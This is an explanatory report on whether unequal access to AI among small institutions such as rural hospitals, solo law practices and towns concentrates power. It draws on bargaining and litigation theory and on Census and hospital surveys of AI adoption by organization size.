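# Does unequal access to AI among small institutions concentrate power?

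## The question and the three links it depends on

Small institutions are organizations that serve a public or professional need with few staff, such as rural hospitals, solo law practices and town governments. They often deal with much larger parties, many of which now use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide what to pay, file and offer. Unequal access to AI concentrates power if the side with better access gets better terms, and if those terms, repeated over years, leave fewer organizations controlling money and decisions.

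Spanish Peaks Regional Health Center runs a nonprofit 20-bed hospital, a nursing home and several clinics in rural Huerfano County, Colorado. Insurers deny some of its claims every day, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported, sometimes because a clerk entered the wrong code or the insurer wants more information. For each denial, an employee has to look up the denial code, research the file and write an appeal. The staff cannot get to all of them, so they start with the largest sums, and the hospital automatically loses any appeal that misses its deadline. Insurers pay about 90% of the hospital's claims on first submission, which its chief financial officer, Daron Hashir, considers typical for a rural hospital of that size. Hashir put the average denial at $5,000 to $25,000. The hospital also has losses that are never recorded as denials, because an insurer pays late or takes back a payment without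 issuing a denial code.

In 2026 the hospital began a trial with Iterate AI, a Denver company. The company's software matches claims with insurers' replies, finds missing payments and drafts an appeal in minutes, quoting the insurer's contractual obligations. An employee then reviews the appeal. Iterate AI had only part of the hospital's past data, so nobody could calculate how much the tool would recover. But Hashir said losses could reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, enough to determine whether some services continue.

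Insurers have such tools too. They review care before it happens, which is called prior authorization, and review claims afterwards to decide whether and how much to pay. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes how both insurers and health care providers use AI in these reviews. It cites a regulators' survey in which 84% of 93 insurers used AI or machine learning for some purpose. The Colorado Sun did not name any insurer or report whether AI was involved in the denials at Spanish Peaks.

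### Who the small institutions are

In medicine, the small institutions are rural hospitals, independent hospitals (those outside any multi-hospital system) and practices with a few doctors. Their main counterparties are health insurers and the vendors of their records and billing software. The insurers negotiate rates with them and decide their claims.

In law, the small institutions are solo practitioners, small firms and the legal aid offices that represent people who cannot pay. They face large firms and corporate litigants such as banks, landlords and debt collectors, some of which file the same kind of case thousands of times. In local government, the small institutions are towns and small counties, where one clerk and a part-time attorney may handle a software contract one week and a developer's rezoning application the next.

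The three fields differ in who decides when the parties disagree. A judge decides a lawsuit, a council votes on a rezoning, and an insurer rules on a claim itself, at least until the dispute reaches an outside reviewer. AI that produces better arguments should matter most where a neutral person reads them.

### Bargaining power and outside options

CORE Econ's *Glossary*, part of a free economics textbook, defines bargaining power as a party's advantage in securing a larger share of the gains an interaction makes possible. A bargaining asymmetry is a lasting difference in bargaining power between two parties who keep dealing with each other. Much of a party's bargaining power comes from its outside option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement.

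In an example from CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, a polluting firm bargains with a worker who could move away and have a quality of life of 50. The firm makes the first offer, so it leaves the worker 51, just enough to stay, and keeps 169. If life elsewhere improves to 80, the firm has to offer 81 and keeps 139, even though the worker is no better at negotiating.

A hospital with a denied claim also has an outside option, which is worth whatever an appeal would bring minus the cost of making it. If nobody has time to write the appeal, the option is worth nothing, and the insurer has no financial reason to settle. An appeal can be worth a good deal. KFF Health News' *AI Streamlines Prior Authorizations And Billing But Raises Costs* includes a MedPage Today report that independent reviewers overturned between 30% and 78% of the denials that reached them. People who persist that far probably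 have stronger cases than those who give up, so the same rates would not apply to every abandoned denial. Making appeals easier to draft therefore improves the hospital's position even if the insurer's software is far better.

It does much less in a negotiation over rates. There, a hospital's alternative to a deal is to leave the insurer's network. Bloomberg Government's *Insurers Warn of Risks as Rural Hospitals Drop Medicare Plans* describes some rural hospitals doing this with private Medicare plans. Whether a hospital can afford to leave depends on how many of its patients the insurer covers and where else those patients could go.

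### What AI capability consists of

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can do tasks such as summarizing a contract or drafting a letter. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers build agents by giving the model tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer. For example, a chatbot can explain an insurer's denial, while an agent can find the denial, pull the patient's file and prepare the appeal.

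Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Most users reach them through the developer's servers, on the developer's terms. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and run the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the skill.

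Surveys usually measure the adoption gap, the difference between the shares of large and small organizations that use AI at all. A clinic where one doctor asks a chatbot about drug interactions and an insurer that runs every claim through a predictive model both count as adopters. But bargaining depends on the capability gap, the difference in what organizations can do with AI.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) separates the capability gap into differences in whether an organization can get and use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many it can run. Quality includes reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to outside systems and databases, and disposition, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service. Running many agents helps because they can try different approaches to a hard problem at once, although near-identical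 agents soon start to duplicate each other's work. The results also depend on how well the agents fit into daily work and on what their users know, so two organizations can pay for the same subscription and get quite different value from it.

A small institution can download and run an open-weight model without anybody's permission. But as Sharp and colleagues point out, computing power, engineering and expertise then become the scarce inputs, and a 20-bed hospital is short of all three. The hospital can avoid most of that burden by renting access to a model on somebody else's servers, but it then depends on the provider's prices and updates.

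### The chain that a yes requires

Power concentration means a lasting shift of decisions, income or control to fewer organizations. Definitions in the AI risk literature are often broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, puts the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of benefits under one heading. The two can come apart. If AI saves every hospital money but saves large hospitals more, the benefits are unequal, yet nobody has lost control of anything. A yes to the question needs more than that. Three things have to be true:

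1. The capability link: small institutions have less AI capability than the parties they deal with.
2. The terms link: that gap worsens the terms they get, such as prices, payments, settlements and contract clauses.
3. The accumulation link: worse terms add up to closures, mergers or lasting dependence.

Each link needs its own evidence, but the easiest facts to collect concern the capability link. An insurer can have much better AI than a hospital without paying the hospital any less. The contract may already fix the price, an outside reviewer may reverse the bad denials, or the hospital's simple tool may be good enough for the job. Trends in outcomes are also inconclusive. Kodiak, a consultancy cited by The Colorado Sun, found that insurers initially denied 11.6% of claims in 2025, up from 10.2% in 2021. AI spread over those years, but much else changed too, and the figure does not separate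 small hospitals from large ones.

Bad terms could also cause the capability gap rather than result from it, because a hospital that loses money cannot buy software or hire people to run it. Small size may also cause both. Establishing the terms link requires changing one side's AI while holding everything else fixed, or finding a situation that comes close to that.

The accumulation link has good evidence of its own, which shows how separate the links can be. In *Rural Hospitals at Risk of Closing* (January 2026), the Center for Healthcare Quality and Payment Reform counts more than 100 rural hospital closures in a decade. Another 44 hospitals have given up inpatient care since the beginning of 2023 to qualify for federal grants. The center, a policy organization that campaigns for higher payments to rural hospitals, mostly blames private insurers for paying less than the care costs. An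 emergency room needs staff around the clock however few patients come, so each visit costs more in a small town. By October 2026, the center's count of rural hospitals at risk was nearly 700, about one in three, according to *Nearly 700 Rural Hospitals Are at Risk of Closing* by Potter (2026), a former insurance industry publicist who now criticizes the industry.

Bloomberg Government cites Medicare's advisory commission, which estimates that private Medicare plans affect hospital finances much less than the center suggests. If the center is right, its account supports the claim that poor terms can close a hospital, but it doesn't mention AI. The center also describes many rural hospitals that make a profit because private plans pay them well. Small hospitals got both good and bad terms for reasons unrelated to software.

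The sums involved are another reason for caution. The center estimates that adequate payments would cost about $6 billion a year, or more than $8 million for each hospital at risk. Hashir hoped to recover part of several hundred thousand dollars. The comparison is crude, since that figure comes from a partial sample at one hospital, but it suggests that payment rates affect a hospital's survival far more than appeals do. If so, AI would close many hospitals only if it affected those rates or if the hospitals were already close to closing.

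Power can also move without a closure. A struggling hospital may join a large system and stay open, while decisions about its services move to a head office. *The Commercial Alternative to Traditional Medicare*, from the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health, summarizes a Chartis report. At the time of that report, more than 60% of rural hospitals already belonged to larger systems, and 55% of independent rural hospitals were losing money, compared with 50% of all rural hospitals.

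### Three gaps that are easily confused

"The AI divide" can refer to at least three comparisons. One is the size gap between small and large organizations of the same kind. Spanish Peaks is testing a tool on old data, while CommonSpirit Health, a national hospital system, uses AI to protect its revenue. Its chief executive says in *Health systems bet on AI to curb denials and protect cash* (Kacik and Broderick, 2026) that it does so because insurers sometimes use AI to cut that revenue. Large systems can also pay for lawsuits that few 20-bed hospitals could afford. *Texas hospitals sue Independence Blue Cross over denied claims* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that five hospitals affiliated with the HCA chain sued an insurer over denied claims in September 2026.

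The counterparty gap is between a small institution and whoever it deals with, and it most directly affects the terms. It does not closely match the size gap. Iterate's head of sales described a large provider with 10 million rows of claims data and 20 to 25 people to review them, so even big hospitals may be badly outmatched by insurers. A small hospital can also lose ground without falling behind its insurer. If large systems start appealing everything and insurers respond with stricter rules for everyone, the hospitals with the fewest staff will find those rules hardest to meet.

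The supplier gap is between everyone who uses AI and the few companies that develop it. The hospital and the insurer are on the same side of this gap, as customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, finds that concentration rises upstream, from the models toward the inputs they need. It also cites Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that economies of scale in computing power, data and talent push the market for models toward a few firms.

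A policy can narrow one of these gaps and widen another. Suppose a state gives every rural hospital the same excellent AI appeals agent, rented from a single developer. The size gap shrinks, and the counterparty gap probably does too, but the developer gains several hundred dependent customers.

### The case for levelling

The rival hypothesis is that cheap AI narrows old gaps by giving small organizations expertise they could never afford. Large insurers and law firms have had specialists for decades, and KFF notes that insurers were using decision rules to approve treatment well before the current generation of AI. Clinics, solo lawyers and town clerks are new to this kind of help. An AI agent makes an organization with forty appeals specialists faster, but it lets an organization with none file appeals that would otherwise have lapsed. Spanish Peaks hopes for roughly this second effect.

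Some evidence supports this. Sharp and colleagues cite several workplace studies in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff, though they doubt this will continue once agents run whole processes by themselves. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*, LaPointe (2026) reports that insurers, citing their own studies, blame providers' AI billing tools for higher costs, while the toolmakers blame the billing system. If the insurers are right, AI has moved money toward hospitals and doctors, though perhaps mainly toward the large ones.

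The usual reply is that the stronger side can adapt. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva warns that insurers could use AI to predict from past claims which people will not appeal. The same method would work on hospitals that let small claims lapse, but it would work less well once every hospital could appeal everything at almost no cost.

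The disagreement depends on whether the value of AI levels off. If a cheap agent handles a claims appeal nearly as well as the best one, the smallest organizations should gain the most, and their terms should move closer to those of larger ones. But the advantage should grow with an organization's size if results keep improving with better models, more agents and more data. The answer may well differ between a routine appeal, where a competent letter is often enough, and a rate negotiation, where an insurer can draw on years of claims from every hospital in the region.

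## What theory predicts about unequal AI in bargaining and disputes

Economists study what two parties gain from a deal and how they divide the gain, while legal scholars study who can afford to press a claim in a dispute and who gives up. Their predictions about unequal AI depend on which part of the bargain or dispute AI changes.

### How two parties split a deal

The mathematician John Nash published the standard model of bargaining in 1950. Suppose an insurer and a rural hospital would get a combined $10 million a year in value if they signed a contract. Without one, the hospital would get $3 million, because some of the patients would still come and pay in other ways, and the insurer would get $5 million by sending its members elsewhere. These outside options total $8 million, so the contract creates a surplus of $2 million. In Nash's solution, each side gets its outside option plus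 half the surplus, so the hospital gets $4 million and the insurer gets $6 million.

Later versions add a bargaining weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the hospital's share of the surplus:

hospital's payoff = its outside option + weight × (total value − both outside options)

If the insurer becomes the better negotiator and the hospital's bargaining weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the hospital gets $3.5 million. The insurer cannot push the hospital below $3 million, however well it negotiates, because the hospital would walk away. If the weight stays at 0.25 but the hospital's outside option rises to $4 million, the surplus shrinks to $1 million and the hospital gets $4.25 million, a gain of $750,000. With a weight of 0.5, the hospital would have gained only $500,000 from the same change. Weaker negotiators therefore gain more from better alternatives, and a tool that helps a hospital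 find another insurer may be worth more than one that helps it negotiate.

Nash's model does not explain where the weight comes from. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein offered patience as one explanation. In his model, the two sides take turns making offers, and a dollar is worth less to each side the later it arrives. Let a be what a dollar in the next round is worth to the hospital today, and b what it is worth to the insurer. Each side's offer has to be worth as much to the other side as refusing and making a counteroffer one round later. Only one pair of offers, one from each side, meets this condition. If the insurer goes first, its share of the surplus is (1 − a) / (1 − ab), and the hospital accepts at once.

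If delay costs each side 1% per round, the insurer gets just over half. If delay costs the hospital 5% and the insurer 1%, the insurer gets 84%. The hospital never waits, but both sides know that waiting would hurt it more.

In Nash's model, any improvement in the hospital's outside option raises its payoff. But in versions of Rubinstein's model where a party can leave for good, the outside option matters only if it is better than what the party would get by staying, because otherwise nobody believes the threat to leave. In those versions, a tool that improves the hospital's outside option might not raise its payoff if staying is still better.

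### What AI can change

AI can make delays in bargaining easier to bear. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that bargaining models assume impatience because people's time is scarce, whereas an AI agent mainly needs computing power. An agent can start negotiating earlier, talk to many counterparties at once and hold out for longer. That would remove part of a small hospital's disadvantage. But the hospital also needs money soon to pay its staff, and a negotiating agent doesn't remove that pressure.

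AI can also reduce the work of preparing for a negotiation. An insurer negotiates contracts all year, while a small hospital may negotiate with that insurer once every few years. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that AI agents drawing on millions of past transactions could give every user the negotiating power of someone who makes such deals often. This would raise the hospital's bargaining weight if its agent had access to relevant deals, but hospital contracts are often confidential.

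AI agents can improve an institution's outside options if they make it easier to search for other partners. But there may be no alternative partner in a county where one insurer covers most patients.

The effect of information is harder to predict. The basic versions of both models assume that each side knows the other's alternatives. In practice, an insurer is uncertain about the lowest offer a hospital would accept. This gives the hospital some protection, because an offer that is too low might lose the deal. An insurer that could predict the hospital's limit would offer just above it. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar problem with personalized prices, which can make a market more efficient while letting firms take more from particular customers. They expect customers' agents to respond by withholding information.

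### When an appeal is worth filing

An appeal is worth filing if the probability of winning, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the cost of filing. Suppose an insurer underpays a clinic by $50 and the clinic has a 50% chance of winning an appeal. The appeal is worth $25 on average, so if it takes $30 of staff time, the clinic does better to accept the loss. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $5, the clinic gains $20 on average by appealing.

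The cost of appealing also determines how much an insurer can underpay before the clinic appeals. At $30 per appeal, with the same chance of winning, the clinic ignores any shortfall below $60. At $5, it ignores only shortfalls below $10. The tool can therefore protect the clinic even on claims it never appeals, as long as the insurer knows the clinic has it.

Larger disputes often end in settlements, and the cost of continuing the dispute affects the amount. Suppose a hospital disputes an insurer's denial of a $5,000 claim, again with a 50% chance of winning. If an appeal would cost the hospital $1,000 and the insurer $200, the hospital should accept anything above $1,500 and the insurer should pay up to $2,700, which gives a midpoint of $2,100. If AI cuts the hospital's cost to $200, the midpoint rises to $2,500, although the claim is no stronger. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*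 (2026) describes this effect in lawsuits. Parties with higher litigation costs may have to accept lower settlements, and affordable AI advice could reduce the difference early in a dispute.

An insurer could undo some of this if it could predict which clinics will appeal. Suppose that 20% of clinics never appeal and the rest always do, and that each appeal costs the insurer $40 to handle. When the insurer underpays a clinic that doesn't appeal, it keeps $50. When it underpays a clinic that appeals, it keeps the $50 half the time but always pays the $40, so it loses $15 on average. If it cannot tell the clinics apart, it would lose an average of $2 per claim by underpaying them all, so it has no reason to do so, and the clinics that appeal protect the rest from underpayment.

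With software that identifies the 20%, the insurer can underpay only those clinics and keep $50 every time. Nobody appeals, so there are no reversals for a regulator to notice. Clinics without the tool lose the protection their neighbors gave them. The example assumes an insurer willing to underpay on purpose, which contracts and regulators restrict. Only billing data can show what insurers actually do.

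The arithmetic also assumes that the chance of winning stays the same when appeals get cheaper, but it may fall because people will file weaker cases. In *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in US federal civil cases, complaints that appeared to be AI-written were dismissed more often than others. Reviewers and opponents will also adapt. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law paper on when courts should consider AI output, leaves AI's overall effect on which disputes people litigate for separate analysis.

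### Why repeat players come out ahead

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) gave the classic explanation of why large organizations tend to win disputes even when courts apply the rules impartially. Galanter, an American law professor, distinguished one-shotters, who rarely go to court, from repeat players, who fight many similar disputes. An accident victim is a one-shotter, and the insurance company is a repeat player. A repeat player in the full sense expects more disputes of the same kind, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests.

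A repeat player writes the standard contract and keeps records with future disputes in mind. It has specialists, and its staff get to know the court's clerks. It can take gambles that would ruin a one-shotter, because its wins and losses average out over many cases.

A frequent litigant also cares about the rules a case might establish. It can settle cases likely to set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one, so precedents tend to move in its favor. Galanter cites a study of disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its conduct in future cases.

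Delay helps whoever already holds the money, which in a payment dispute is usually the insurer. Galanter noted that courts have far more claims than they can fully hear, which raises costs and pushes claimants to settle. He also suggested that the most successful repeat players may be the ones whose opponents give up.

A rural hospital doesn't fit well into either of Galanter's categories, repeat player or one-shotter. It gains plenty of experience from filing claims every day, but it has a lot at stake and few resources. Galanter noted similar cases, in which people deal with an agency continually but can afford only one attempt at a lawsuit. In *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, Epp separates the advantage of having resources from that of repeat play. Cheap AI can supply some of the expertise that comes with repeat play, but not the cash to survive a long dispute.

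Cheap AI should weaken the advantages that come from specialist knowledge and low costs per case. It may strengthen the ability to accept losses in some cases to gain more across many, and to choose which cases to fight, since both depend on predicting outcomes. Engstrom and Gelbach, in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, similarly argue that document-search tools will gradually reduce concern about high and unequal litigation costs, while outcome-prediction tools could widen the information gap between litigants. Engstrom and Engstrom, in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, reject the idea that legal technology will democratize the courts, because groups of corporations and law firms have privileged access to data and technical skill.

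Both works predate today's AI agents and may underestimate how much technical skill anyone can now rent. The argument about data is less dated, because a stronger model does not give a solo lawyer the record of what an insurer paid to settle its last 10,000 cases.

### When both sides spend more

In many disputes, which economists call contests, each side's chance of winning depends on how much it spends relative to the other. In the simplest version, which Gordon Tullock developed, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If $10,000 is at stake and the sides are equally efficient, each spends $2,500. Each still wins half the time, as if neither had spent anything, but together they have spent $5,000, half the value of the prize. Neither side can stop spending on its own, because a side that makes no effort loses.

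Now suppose both sides get an AI system that halves the cost of a given amount of effort. Each side then puts in twice the effort and writes longer filings, but still spends $2,500.

If only the insurer has the system, and each dollar the insurer spends buys three times as much effort as a dollar the hospital spends, the hospital's chance of winning falls to 25%. Each side spends $1,875, so the hospital nets $625 on average and the insurer $5,625. If the hospital then gets the same system, its average net gain rises to $2,500, but the dispute becomes more wasteful because combined spending rises from $3,750 to $5,000.

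These averages understate the problem for a small institution. The hospital has to pay its $2,500 before it knows the result, and a few losses in a row could leave it short of cash. An insurer with thousands of disputes can expect results close to the average. Like the car manufacturer, the insurer may also value a win more than its opponent does, and therefore spend more.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) describes a contest already under way between websites and developers of AI agents. Websites block the agents, developers find ways around the blocks, and the websites build new ones. Neither side keeps an advantage for long, and the contest uses up value that neither recovers.

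The contest model fits disputes that leave room for argument, such as one over the meaning of a vague contract clause. It fits much less well when a reviewer checks a claim against written criteria. For example, once an appeal shows that the patient met the criteria, another hundred pages should not change the decision.

### When agents act for both sides

Sharp and colleagues' framework covers the availability, quality and quantity of agents. They expect agents to create inequalities that earlier technology did not. First, agents let people delegate work at scale. A spreadsheet makes a billing clerk faster, but running hundreds of agents is more like directing a workforce. Second, agents can compete directly with each other. If they negotiate at machine speed, the result may depend more on the agents than on the people they represent.

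Sharp and colleagues expect most users to get basic agents, but access to the most valuable uses to remain unequal, because companies charge more for better reasoning and for large numbers of agents. Data could widen the gap, because a dominant firm's data improve its agents, better agents attract more customers, and those customers supply more data. Users with few other resources are also likely to depend more on their agents, so a fault or interruption would hurt them more. For example, a town with one clerk has nobody to take over if its agent stops working.

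The framework has no estimate of how much a better agent is worth, and Sharp and colleagues say that automated negotiation is still largely unmeasured. They also give reasons why the gap could stay small. Several limited agents can outperform a more advanced one if they differ enough, and a cheaper agent may be good enough for most tasks if the gains from extra quality shrink. In the contest model, by contrast, extra agents keep helping as long as they add effort.

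### The case that cheap bargaining helps small parties

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could resolve many conflicts through private deals if transaction costs were low. These are the costs of finding the other party, negotiating and enforcing the agreement. Obadia (2026), in a program thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already sharply reducing them.

In the 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents that bargain on people's behalf would help those who are too scattered to bargain today. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a developer wants to build an ugly building in a residential neighborhood. Each homeowner privately tells an agent the lowest payment they would accept, and the agents combine these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. In another,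 the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a price for accepting a factory's pollution.

Galanter proposed organizing one-shotters into groups that could act as repeat players, such as tenant unions. AI agents would make such groups much easier to form. Independent hospitals might use agents to deal with an insurer as a group, although antitrust law limits joint negotiation over prices.

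Shahidi and colleagues also argue that the best human negotiators are scarce and therefore expensive, while software costs almost nothing to copy, so the same agent can work for a town clerk and for a developer. That should shrink the advantage of being able to pay for the best help. The advantage would return if an agent's performance depended on how much computing power it used, because the side with more at stake would buy more. Shahidi and colleagues doubt that more computing power would keep improving performance indefinitely.

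They also warn about congestion. When AI makes applying for jobs almost effortless, employers can get so many applications that they struggle to pick the right person. Appeals could become congested too. If every hospital appealed every denial, reviewers would take longer to decide, and insurers would hold the disputed money in the meantime.

Lower transaction costs make more deals possible, but they don't guarantee small parties a good share of the gains. Although nobody has to accept a deal that leaves them worse off, the split depends on the parties' outside options and patience. Krier accepts this, and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now. The law also affects who pays. Neighbors have to pay a factory to stop polluting if it has the right to pollute, but the factory has to pay them if they have a right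 to clean air.

The stronger party may also control the channel through which agents communicate. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on work by Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild argues that large platforms could keep a disproportionate share of the gains by restricting how agents communicate across services. Pattison and colleagues find that current laws and terms of service let platforms block or degrade users' agents, often in secret. An insurer that takes appeals only through its own website could block or degrade a hospital's agent in the same way.

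### When each prediction holds

Small institutions should gain ground on their counterparties when the cost of a routine task holds them back and adequate work is enough. For example, AI could help a clinic appeal to an independent reviewer over a medical coding error. For this to work, the reviewer needs time to read the appeal, and the insurer has to accept documents prepared by an AI agent. The tool also has to reach the smallest clinics, because an insurer that can predict clinics' behavior will look for the ones without it.

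Larger organizations should gain when the result depends on outdoing the other side, as in rate negotiations and high-value lawsuits. Even with an AI agent as good as the insurer's, a hospital could get poor rates because the insurer has more data, can wait longer and can turn to other hospitals.

The same hospital could therefore win more appeals and still end up in a weaker position overall. *A Classic at 25*, a later reflection on Galanter's article, argues that doing well in court has relatively little to do with the power of the "haves." For hospitals, too, payment rates probably matter more than appeals.

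The theories differ most clearly about what happens when both sides get the same AI. If the cost of routine work is the weaker side's main obstacle, its terms should improve. If relative effort decides the outcome, its terms should stay about the same, while both sides produce more paperwork. Experiments that vary the AI on each side of a negotiation can test this directly.

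## Surveys of who uses AI, by size of organization

Theories of bargaining assume unequal access to AI, and surveys are the main evidence of how unequal it is. In most surveys, larger organizations are more likely to use AI, but the gap varies widely by field and type of AI. The gap between the largest and smallest American businesses was about 17 percentage points in autumn 2026. The gap between hospitals that belong to systems and independent hospitals was nearly 50 points for one type of AI. The gap among law firms may be fairly small.

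### American businesses

The Census Bureau runs the largest of these surveys, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample is 1.2 million businesses, and the bureau sends the survey to about 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business gets it once every 12 weeks. Since November 2025, the bureau has asked whether the business used AI in "any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. Before that, it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services," which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

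Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses reported using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% among those with four or fewer. Over those months, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller firms, so the gap probably widened.

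Small firms' use then grew too. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to October 4, 2026:

| Employees | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Size makes little difference below 50 employees. A business with three employees is about as likely to use AI as one with 30, and slightly more likely than one with 15. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) call this pattern J-shaped in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the same survey. The main divide is between organizations with hundreds of employees and smaller ones.

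That gap has stayed about the same since the summer. In WeWork's *The New AI Divide*, which analyzes Census figures published in July, 38.8% of the largest firms and 20.8% of the smallest used AI, a difference of 18 points. In Willison's averages, the difference is 17.4 points. The July figures come from a single survey, so the small decline may not reflect a real change.

In the two weeks ending November 1, 25.0% of all businesses reported using AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tracker of Census Bureau data. By then the bureau had changed its question again. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI," which it explains used to be called AI. The overall share barely moved after the change. The share for health care and social assistance fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had also dropped three points between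 two earlier surveys with the same wording.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by number of employees, the figure was 32%. Most firms are tiny, but a small institution such as a clinic negotiates with insurers that employ thousands of people, so the weighted figure is closer to the odds that the other side uses AI. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, the share using AI reached 50% to 60%.

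The bureau's figures by industry allow a rough comparison between hospitals and insurers. In WeWork's analysis, 36.0% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in July, compared with 24.7% of health care businesses. But the first category includes small insurance agencies and the second includes child care centers, so the regulators' survey that found 84% of 93 insurers using AI is probably a better guide to what hospitals face.

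Figures for narrower groups can change sharply within months. Among finance and insurance firms with 250 or more employees, the share using AI fell by 10.2 points between January and July, to 42.2%. Among those with 100 to 249 employees, it rose by 10.9 points, to 62.7%. It is more likely that few firms in each group answered than that large banks and insurers gave up AI on that scale. Only about 10% of businesses respond to the survey, as Bonney and colleagues note.

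Other sources have much higher totals. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares the Census survey with a McKinsey survey and data from Ramp, a company that provides corporate payment cards. In the McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI, but 36% of them worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, although Ramp's sample is not representative of American businesses.

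These differences in sample and definition affect the results more than business size does, so a figure for small firms from one survey cannot be compared with a figure for large firms from another.

### Hospitals

The divide among hospitals is much wider, at least between system members and independents. Every year, the American Hospital Association sends hospitals' chief executives a survey about information technology and asks them to pass it to whoever knows most about it. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024. Researchers weight the answers to make the sample resemble American hospitals as a whole in size, ownership, location and several other respects.

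The survey covers predictive AI, which estimates the chance of an event such as a patient returning to the hospital within a month, and generative AI, which produces new material such as a draft discharge summary. The shares below count only AI built into a hospital's electronic health record, the software that holds patients' files.

| Type of hospital | Predictive AI, 2023 | Predictive AI, 2024 | Generative AI, 2024 |
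|---|---|---|---|
| System member | 81% | 86% | 38.5% |
| Independent | 31% | 37% | 16.3% |
| Urban | 77% | 81% | 35.5% |
| Rural | 48% | 56% | 25.4% |
| 400 or more beds | 90% | 96% | 42.4% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% | 59% | 26.8% |

The share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, with increases in every group in the table. But the gap between system members and independent hospitals only shrank from 50 percentage points to 49, and the gap between urban and rural hospitals shrank from 29 points to 25.

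*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analyzes answers from 2,174 hospitals. Overall, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI. The gap between system members and independents was 22 percentage points, less than half the gap for predictive AI, mainly because fewer hospitals of any kind used generative AI. System members were about 2.4 times as likely as independents to use generative AI, and about 2.3 times as likely to use predictive AI. About 69% of independents didn't use generative AI and either had no plans to within a year or didn't know, compared with 32% of system members.

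Much of the gap seems to depend on the record software a hospital already has. In 2024, 49% of hospitals that used Epic, the most common electronic health record, had generative AI, compared with 3% of those that used CPSI/Evident, which mostly serves small community hospitals. When Everson and colleagues compared hospitals with similar record software, size, finances and experience with predictive AI, independent hospitals were about as likely as system members to use generative AI or to plan to within a year. That result may understate the disadvantage of independence, because it adjusts for experience with predictive AI, which independents are much less likely to have.

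By 2025, AI use had spread widely. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzes answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. Of these hospitals, 77% used generative AI, 69% used predictive AI and 81% used at least one. The most common use was the ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which 73% of hospitals had.

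The jump from 31.5% to 77% exaggerates the growth, because the 2025 survey also asked about AI outside the electronic health record. Counting only AI within the record, as in 2024, the figure for generative AI is 61%. Even that comparison is doubtful, because on the same definition the share of hospitals with predictive AI fell from 71% to 57%, and so many hospitals are unlikely to have removed it in a year. The new question probably led some respondents to classify the same tools differently, and the researchers also treated "don't know" answers differently in the two years.

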